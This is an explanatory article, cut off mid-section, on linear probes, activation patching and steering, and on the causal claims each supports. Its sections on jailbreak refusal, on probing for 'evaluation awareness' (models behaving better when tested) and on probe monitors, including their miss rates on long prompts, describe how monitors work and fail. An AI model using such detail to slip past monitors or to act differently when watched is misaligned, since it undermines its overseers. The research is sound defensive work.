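# Activation patching, linear probes and steering vectors: what each shows and where causal claims go wrong

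## Reading, replacing and adding activations: the basics

Linear probes, activation patching and steering vectors are methods for studying a language model through its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an output. A linear probe predicts some property of the text, such as its sentiment, from an activation. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text, and steering adds a vector to an activation. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for this research: good results on a finite set of test prompts don't show which mechanism produced them.

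### From text to next-token scores

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. It keeps one vector per token position and revises these vectors layer by layer; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Ideally, "Paris" gets the highest probability. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt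 and repeats the process.

Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. For the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) At any depth, the vector equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, but the stream does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands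 in large ones.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. The word that decides the answer in the example is "Eiffel", but the model makes its prediction at "in", so something has to carry information about the tower forward. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and computes a set of weights $A$ that sum to one. Its output at position $t$ is

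$$W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'},$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights $A$ determine which positions the head draws on; the two matrices determine what it takes from them and in what form it writes the result. As Elhage and colleagues stress, one can study these two things separately.

An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the residual stream's width. The entries after the nonlinear function are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing.

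Because every head and every MLP adds its own term to the sum, a researcher can replace one term and leave the others unchanged. Researchers call each separately replaceable part a component. A 20-token prompt in a 96-layer model produces 1,920 residual-stream vectors, counting only the one at the end of each layer, and a finding about one of them is specific to its layer and position.

### Directions, features and three measures

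A direction is a unit vector $w$ in the space of activations. The dot product $w \cdot h$ gives the amount of $h$ that lies along it. Researchers often look for concepts along directions rather than in single neurons, partly because the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole stream, and all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

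According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions correspond to concepts, so $w \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding $w$ to $h$ shifts the related behaviour. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak form covers only some. Most work on probes and steering assumes at least the weak form. Barez and colleagues cite several representations that do not fit the hypothesis and treat it as a useful approximation for certain settings.

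A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding directions without naming the concepts first. It is a small network, separate from the model, that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, several times longer than $h$ and mostly zeros. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get $\hat h$. Standard training minimises

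$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous strengths. Afterwards someone (these days often another language model) looks at the texts on which a feature is strong and gives it a label. Nothing in this objective involves the model's output, so a well-trained SAE can contain features that the model makes no use of.

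Three measures come up throughout the literature.

- The logit difference is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for another, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome".
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one: 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.
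- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$. It is zero only if the two are identical, and researchers use it to express how much an intervention has disturbed a model's predictions overall.

### Three operations on an activation

To read an activation, a researcher computes

$$s = w \cdot h$$

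and compares the score $s$ with a threshold. This is a linear probe at work; the vector $w$ comes from fitting labelled examples. The model runs exactly as it would have run anyway.

Replacing an activation means

$$h \leftarrow h',$$

where $h'$ is the activation at the matching place in a run on another prompt. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, $h'$ might come from "The Colosseum is in". The model computes everything after that place in the usual way from the new value, and the researcher notes how far the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" has moved. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the general form of this measurement as the output metric in the normal run minus the same metric with the intermediate value changed, and call it an indirect effect. One can patch in either direction between the two runs.

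The third operation is to add a vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector, often the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers usually add the vector at each new token as the model writes, then judge the resulting text.

Patching inserts a vector that the model computed on some text. The sum $h + \alpha v$ need not match any activation that a text would produce, and with a large enough $\alpha$ it almost certainly does not. Reading and adding both need a vector, and a researcher can use the probe's $w$ as the steering vector $v$. However, $w \cdot h$ and $h + \alpha w$ belong to different experiments, so success at one does not establish that $w$ will succeed at the other.

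### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung, association, concerns what we learn about B by observing A. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm. The second, intervention, concerns what happens to B when someone changes A. Pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. A clinical trial can establish how the drug changes the recovery rate in a group, which is an interventional result, without answering the question about this patient.

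Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on language models and combine it with the statistical idea of an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is decodability, or how well some function of $h$ predicts a label. For patching, it is the change in a chosen output metric, usually averaged over a set of prompts, when one specified activation takes another value. For steering, it is how the output distribution varies with $\alpha$. None of these is the same as whether the model represents honesty, so a paper that reports one of them while discussing whether the model represents honesty is discussing something it did not measure.

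Their worked example is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get a model to comply anyway. Here $y$ is the outcome (refuse or comply) and $h$ is the representation at some layer.

Suppose first that a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and finds that $h$ predicts the label, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. This shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both $h$ and the refusal, which would produce the same correlation. Mueller and colleagues give an example of such an alternative explanation, in which a model might refuse because a request is toxic or because it names a demographic group that toxic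 requests often name. On prompts where the two occur together, a probe could predict refusal equally well in either case.

Suppose the researcher now sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and leaves the rest of the computation alone, which Pearl writes as $do(h := \tilde h)$. If $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differs from the ordinary rate $p(y)$, then changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. The rival explanation from the previous paragraph no longer applies, because the researcher, not an earlier layer, determined the value of $h$. But the result does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the model may also produce refusal, and it may not hold for jailbreaks outside the test set. It is also hard to infer the effect on any one prompt from an average over prompts. A ten-point rise in the refusal rate could come from a small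 shift on every prompt or from a complete reversal on a tenth of them.

The third claim concerns one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak succeeded, with recorded activation $h_0$ and harmful answer $y_0$. The task is to find a value $\tilde h$ that would have made the model refuse if it had replaced $h_0$. Finding one supports a claim about this single pass through the model, not about other prompts.

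Pearl's method for reaching this last rung, the counterfactual, has three steps: infer the background conditions from the observed case, make the change, and compute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. The first step is the obstacle for the patient, because nobody can observe everything about her that mattered. Counterfactuals look much easier to compute for a network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network as a causal model and notes that it contains no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. On that view, one can rerun $x_0$ with the change in place, reusing the same random draws if the model samples its answers.

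Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view, holding that standard patching carries out only the middle step and lacks the structural model that the other two require. They also hold that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. They list as an open question when patching matches true counterfactual reasoning in transformers.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on which variable the counterfactual is about. If it is a particular vector at a particular layer, the network itself is the causal model, and rerunning it gives the answer. For a concept ("would the model have refused, had its internal computation treated the request as harmful?"), somebody must first specify which activations carry the concept and which should stay as they were, and a rerun cannot determine this. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) instead changes the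 input and lets the unmodified network compute all the activations that follow, which keeps them consistent with one another.

### What full access to a model settles

Experiments on neural networks are easier than those in most sciences because a researcher with the model's weights can record every activation, overwrite any of them, and repeat the run as often as needed without changing anything else. The causal graph is also known, because it is the network's computation graph. This may be why the textbook chapter on patching in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method with "definitive causal claims".

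That is correct in a narrow sense, because the measured change is the effect of that replacement on those prompts. But the result is weaker than it sounds, since some effect is almost guaranteed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* observes that interventions on individual neurons reveal causal links to all the neurons downstream, and so merely reproduce the architecture. The interesting claims are about how large and how specific the effect is, and what the changed activation represents.

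*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes three problems with interpretability claims. The most direct is an estimand/claim mismatch, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, as when decodability is offered as proof that a network computes a concept. The other two can remain even when the measurement is flawless. Probes and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, since many different predictors can fit the same activations equally well. The paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation one admits. Interventions suffer from overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that would each suffice to produce the behaviour. Disabling one may then change nothing although the model was using it, and two researchers who each find a different sufficient pathway can arrive at incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. For this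 problem, the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

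## What a linear probe's accuracy shows

Training a linear probe takes little compute and involves little that is specific to language models. Researchers disagree about what they can conclude about the model from a probe's high accuracy.

### Training a probe

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes, by a fairly typical method, to predict whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Safety researchers worry that a model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests than in use. The labelled texts were 1,076 questions from benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and 1,076 user prompts of similar length from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and saved the residual stream at the last token for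 ten layers between 8 and 31. The last token is a common choice because only the final position can draw on the whole prompt.

The next step is to rescale every coordinate to the same mean and variance and fit a logistic regression, separately for each layer. With labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, this means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}.$$

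The sum penalises confident wrong predictions. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, which keeps the fit from relying too heavily on coordinates that happen to separate a few training examples. A least-squares probe replaces the sum with $\sum_i (w\cdot h_i + b - y_i)^2$, which has a closed-form solution. The two fits can reach the same accuracy with noticeably different vectors $w$, which is one reason to be cautious when interpreting any particular $w$.

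Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on 750 questions, using activations with 5,120 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, some hyperplane will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip, so high accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. Researchers therefore score a probe on examples it was not fitted to. One method is five-fold cross-validation, in which they fit the probe on four fifths of the data, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing.

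Picking the best layer can also inflate a probe's reported accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a probe at each of 41 depths and picked the one with the highest cross-validated accuracy. The best of 41 noisy scores is biased upwards, so it is safer to choose the layer on one set of texts and report accuracy on another. The bias hardly matters for a probe that reaches 100%, as theirs did, but if the best layer scored 58% on a two-way choice, it could account for most of the margin above chance.

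### What follows from a high score, and from a low one

High accuracy on held-out texts shows that the label is linearly predictable from these activations, at this layer and position, on texts like those in the test. It doesn't show whether $w$ tracks the concept named in the label or something that merely accompanies it. The model may have computed the property, or it may just be carrying forward words from the prompt that reveal it. The relation may not hold on other kinds of text. It is also possible that nothing later in the model uses this information, and only an intervention can test that. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that removing SAE features that only a truth probe weighted heavily flipped 6% of the model's answers, while removing features that the output was also sensitive to flipped up to 27%.

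A low score is even weaker evidence. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual unembedding matrix. The MLP was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time, so the probe's score greatly understated the information in the activations. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe was accurate too.

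Saurez and colleagues use this case to explain why linear probes usually work. In a standard transformer, the unembedding and the matrices that attention heads use to copy information respond to an activation only through dot products. If two contexts must produce the same output through $w \cdot h$, their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$, so the property shows up along $w$ in both. The argument covers properties that one of the model's own linear maps reads. It doesn't show that the model reads any direction a probe finds.

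A natural response to a failed linear probe is to try a more powerful one, but this creates the opposite problem. According to the literature review in *Excess Separability* (2026), a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. At that point the probe is computing the property itself, so its accuracy is little evidence of what the model has done.

### Checks that need no intervention

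John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe could be succeeding by memorisation. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be class 7. The model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores well on both has low selectivity, so its success on the real task could also come from memorisation.

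Control tasks are less useful for the labels that interest most researchers today, such as whether a whole prompt is harmful. If every prompt is different, memorising random labels doesn't help on held-out prompts, so accuracy there will be at chance regardless of what the probe learned from the real labels. Control tasks also don't detect confounds. A probe that relies on prompt layout to predict the real labels will look highly selective, because layout doesn't predict the random ones.

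In these cases, a more informative baseline is a classifier trained on the input text alone, without any activations. The researcher checks how much better the probe does than this classifier. If word counts predict the label as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model computed anything beyond word counts. *Excess Separability* requires a strict version of this check for detecting benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. Questions are labelled by which of two sets they come from, so the baseline has to be the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets.

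Another baseline trains the probe on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. This copy still mixes information about the prompt's tokens into its residual stream, and a probe can use that information. Only accuracy above this baseline can be attributed to the model's training.

Two further checks test whether a probe is specific to its concept and whether it transfers to new conditions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) scores each concept's probe on the labels of every other concept. A probe for scientific text should predict positive sentiment only at chance; if it doesn't, it has picked up something the two concepts share in that dataset. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests transfer in models that had learned one of five hidden concepts through additional training. The experiment trained a probe under one of sixteen combinations of training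 and prompting conditions, then tested it under all the others. High accuracy under the other combinations rules out a shortcut specific to the one the probe was trained on, though the probe could still rely on a shortcut present in all sixteen.

### When the label follows the dataset

Sahoo and colleagues' probes show how misleading a perfect score can be. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has distinct internal representations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). They used 250 questions of each type and, as is common in this literature, drew each type from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, and a test with 5,000 random relabellings showed that this was not luck.

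But a probe trained to identify the source benchmark would also score 100%, because the two sets of labels are identical. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and one offers two possible answers while the others offer four. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped the two-answer benchmark, the probe still separated the remaining two almost perfectly.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the source, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion, because regressing out the source amounts to subtracting each benchmark's average activation. Once the three groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives the activations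 zero weight, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of reasoning. The researchers concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal along with the format. Their data show that the original 100% accuracy was uninformative about reasoning, but not that the model lacks separate representations for each kind.

Devbunova's design distinguishes the explanations better because it varies format and origin separately. Besides the benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, it includes user prompts that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual chat. The table shows the share of each group that two probes at layer 24 classified as a test.

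| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Ordinary user prompts | User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third groups only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe was nearly perfect on the contrast it was trained on, but almost always wrong when a text's format didn't match its origin. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe's output depended on the template rather than the style. Results at other layers were similar.

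One can object that the model is not told where a prompt came from. A model that was aware of tests might reasonably take a user's question with four lettered options for one, and the first line of a casual dialogue contains little to suggest a test. The result is therefore a reason not to treat the probe's accuracy as evidence of evaluation awareness. It is not evidence that the model lacks that awareness, and Devbunova does not claim that it is.

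The second probe's apparent success is still confounded by the source dataset. Format and origin were decorrelated in training, but all the probe's "user" examples derive from ShareGPT and none of its "test" examples do. The probe also seems to have learned something narrower than "this is a test", since it classified none of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests.

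### Probes as monitors

These limits don't matter if the probe is only used as an alarm. If harmful requests reliably score higher than harmless ones, the alarm works whether $w$ represents harm, vocabulary that goes with harm, or nothing that has a name. Running a probe on everything is also practical, because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that linear probes detect jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation.

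Several laboratories now use probes in this way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines linear probes with external classifiers and performs better than the classifiers alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, below a model that reviews text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the engineering in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected is small but not linear. It came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's output was uncertain gave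 a lower error than using either one alone, though the error bars were wide.

Such systems use two stages mostly because, when harmful requests are rare, most of the first stage's alarms are false. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A monitor that catches 93% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 54 false alarms for every correct one. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but not if it blocks the user.

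A probe can serve as a monitor without any claim about mechanism, but its scores must relate to the labels in the same way when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute, and then tested them on requests that included whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. The harmful sentences may have scored just as high in the long prompts, but they were such a small fraction of the text that they barely raised the average.

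Taking the maximum of a running average instead reduced the misses on long prompts to 1.73%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%, presumably because a longer text has more chances to cross a threshold chosen on short ones. The selected probe, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. More varied training data can also solve the problem. An attention-based probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of the long attacks, while the same kind of probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34%, though the training cost 22 times as much. Accuracy on short prompts could not have predicted any of these results.

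Newer monitors reduce this dependence by training on far more of the kinds of text they will monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent probe for Reflection AI's model Beam on over a million labelled chunks of conversations in which models use tools. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for a monitor that has another language model, Kimi K3, read the text, with the threshold set so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations triggered an alarm. A language model labelled the chunks by applying a written policy and left those without a clear verdict unlabelled, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model on the clearer cases. Other models wrote some of the conversations, which Beam only read. This doesn't matter for detecting harmful content, but it would seriously weaken a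 claim about Beam's intentions.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for catching problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and that this makes monitoring activations more urgent. A judge can label harmful requests by reading the text, but can't label misaligned reasoning that never appears there, so researchers will probably have to train probes on cases they staged themselves. Accuracy on held-out staged cases does not test whether a probe works on real ones.

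## Testing whether decodable information is used

Barez and colleagues note that some of the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. Researchers test whether the model still uses this information by removing or changing it and checking whether the output changes.

### Removing what a probe finds

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. The study examined six properties of words, such as part of speech, grammatical role (the "dependency" label) and whether the word begins a phrase. Linear probes could decode all six from BERT's last layer.

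To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The first step is to fit a linear probe and subtract from every activation its component along the probe's direction,

$$h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length one. That probe now gives every word the same score. A new probe can often still find the property along some other direction, so the researchers fit another one, subtract again, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

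Two controls help interpret a drop in accuracy. The first removes the same number of random directions, because deleting a large part of an activation does harm whatever that part contained. The second supplies the property's true label as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical role.

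Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes this easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
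| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that makes no difference. A probe finds them with 83–85% accuracy, but BERT predicts words just as well without this information. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance was only 0.085, though six data points would be unlikely to reveal a correlation even if one existed.

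When removing information hurt BERT's predictions, the errors were mostly the expected kind. In a version of the experiment with the target word masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began predicting words like "rotate" where "and" belonged.

The phrase-boundary experiment tests only whether BERT's output layer uses the information, because nothing else comes after the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same information from earlier layers, with the target word blanked out, accuracy fell somewhat, with the largest drop around layers 5 to 7. This suggests that BERT does use phrase boundaries, but probably only before the last layer.

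The figures for grammatical role have a different problem. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing up to 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as harmful as removing the targeted ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for the first three properties and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of them. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the label.

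After either mean projection or LEACE, the accuracy of a probe for grammatical role fell to 14%, close to guessing. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% under mean projection and 86.8% under LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical role, but the estimated effect shrinks from 87 points to between 7 and 15. Most of the original drop must have come from damage to other information.

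Even this comparison may overstate the effect of the targeted removal, because a random direction in a large space usually carries less of the activation than a difference between averages does, so removing it is a smaller change. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control to test whether models trained on both images and text rely on vision-related directions when they reason about space in words alone. In eight early layers of Chameleon-7B, removing the direction that separates text from images lowered scores on spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than on symbolic ones. When they instead removed other directions that carried as much of the activation, the difference was −1.9 points, so the size of the change can't explain the effect.

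### Completeness and selectivity

A drop in performance is evidence of use only if the intervention left everything else intact. An unchanged performance is evidence against use only if the intervention removed every form of the property that the model could draw on. Elazar and colleagues call the first demand selectivity and the second completeness. (This selectivity is unrelated to the score of the same name for control tasks.)

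Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned both demands into scores from 0 to 1. They trained a second set of probes, on separate data, to check what an intervention had done. Suppose such a probe outputs the distribution $P$ over labels after the intervention, and a perfect intervention would have produced $P^*$. For an intervention meant to change one label into another, completeness is

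$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \lvert P(z) - P^*(z)\rvert.$$

Selectivity compares the probe's output before and after the intervention in the same way, but for a property that the intervention should not have changed.

They again tested BERT, which had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were supposed to preserve that of the noun next to the blank ("keys"). In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of onto them. It scored 1.00 and 0.72, and it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, as expected if BERT uses this information to pick the verb. Several nonlinear methods reached a completeness of 0.73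 to 0.89, but their selectivity was at most 0.40.

Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a property is much less reliable than changing its value. Removal's low score may partly reflect how they measured it. No English sentence has a countable subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the checking probes had never been given an activation without number and would not necessarily assign each label a probability of one half. Canby and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but they see it as a flaw in the idea of removal itself. Either way, an activation with the property removed is unlike anything the model normally computes, whereas one with the value changed has a natural counterpart (the same sentence with "boys").

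Later work has applied these scores to larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a new editing method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but selectivity was still harder to achieve than completeness in at least one test.

Changing a value also allows a more demanding test, since one can predict a particular new output and not merely worse performance. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, does this by replacing only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction:

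$$h \leftarrow h + (w \cdot h' - w \cdot h)\,w,$$

where $h'$ comes from a run on another prompt. Everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same, so any effect on the answer must come through the probe's own direction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a similar test for models that control robots. If a probe predicts the height of a mug, the researcher shifts the activation along $w$ until the probe's prediction is higher, and then checks whether the robot moves as if the mug were there.

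### When removal changes nothing

Null results are harder to interpret than positive ones. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of why. Suppose an activation contains two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. The model's later layers use the first copy, but a probe happens to read the second. Any edit based on the probe changes only the second copy, so the output stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model ignores grammar.

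Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Tucker and colleagues split BERT's activations in half, the halves contained an estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the whole contained 2.7. Most of the information was therefore present in both halves. To address this, they hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, which forces the probe to learn from every copy.

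An earlier study had found no sign that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used grammatical structure, but the same kind of test with the new probes showed that this was a false negative. When the researchers edited the activations to encode one reading of an ambiguous text, such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the model's answer shifted towards that reading. Editing the activations to encode the correct structure also improved the model's answers to a separate set of difficult questions.

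The result was still null for two other models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit shifted their output probabilities by more than one percentage point. But before any edit, both models answered "yes, it follows" to every test sentence, so the test may have had little chance of detecting whether they used the information.

The model can also compensate for the removal. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of that information, ending only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can turn nonlinear traces back into a linear form. Other components may also take over when one stops contributing, as backup heads do in patching experiments.

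Removing a direction may also have no effect because the researcher chose the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the text–image direction from the model's embedding table and from artificial image tokens. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then estimated the direction from real images that had gone through the model's own image encoder, and removing it hurt spatial reasoning 33.2 points more than symbolic reasoning. If they had stopped after the first 19 attempts, they would have wrongly reported that the larger model lacked the mechanism.

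These possibilities matter when judging recent null results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes on the final states predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and with 92–96% accuracy whether a maze path was valid. But removing a probe's direction hurt performance about as much as removing a random one. Zeroing a whole state at every step hurt far more, lowering Sudoku accuracy by about 19 points.

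Rodrigues and Kang infer that the network doesn't depend on the directions their probes found, which seems right. But the network may still use information about whether a cell breaks a rule. Each state has 512 dimensions, and removing one probe's direction rarely removes the information. INLP had to remove 22 directions for one kind of phrase boundary in BERT and 36 for the other, though each has only two labels. Rodrigues and Kang's sparse autoencoder experiment doesn't settle the question either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. This fits their view that the computation is spread across many directions, but it may also mean that activation strength is a poor way to identify the features that matter.

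### Why a fitted direction can be one the model ignores

For purely statistical reasons, a probe can also find a direction that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) works out why for least-squares probes, which predict a number instead of a class.

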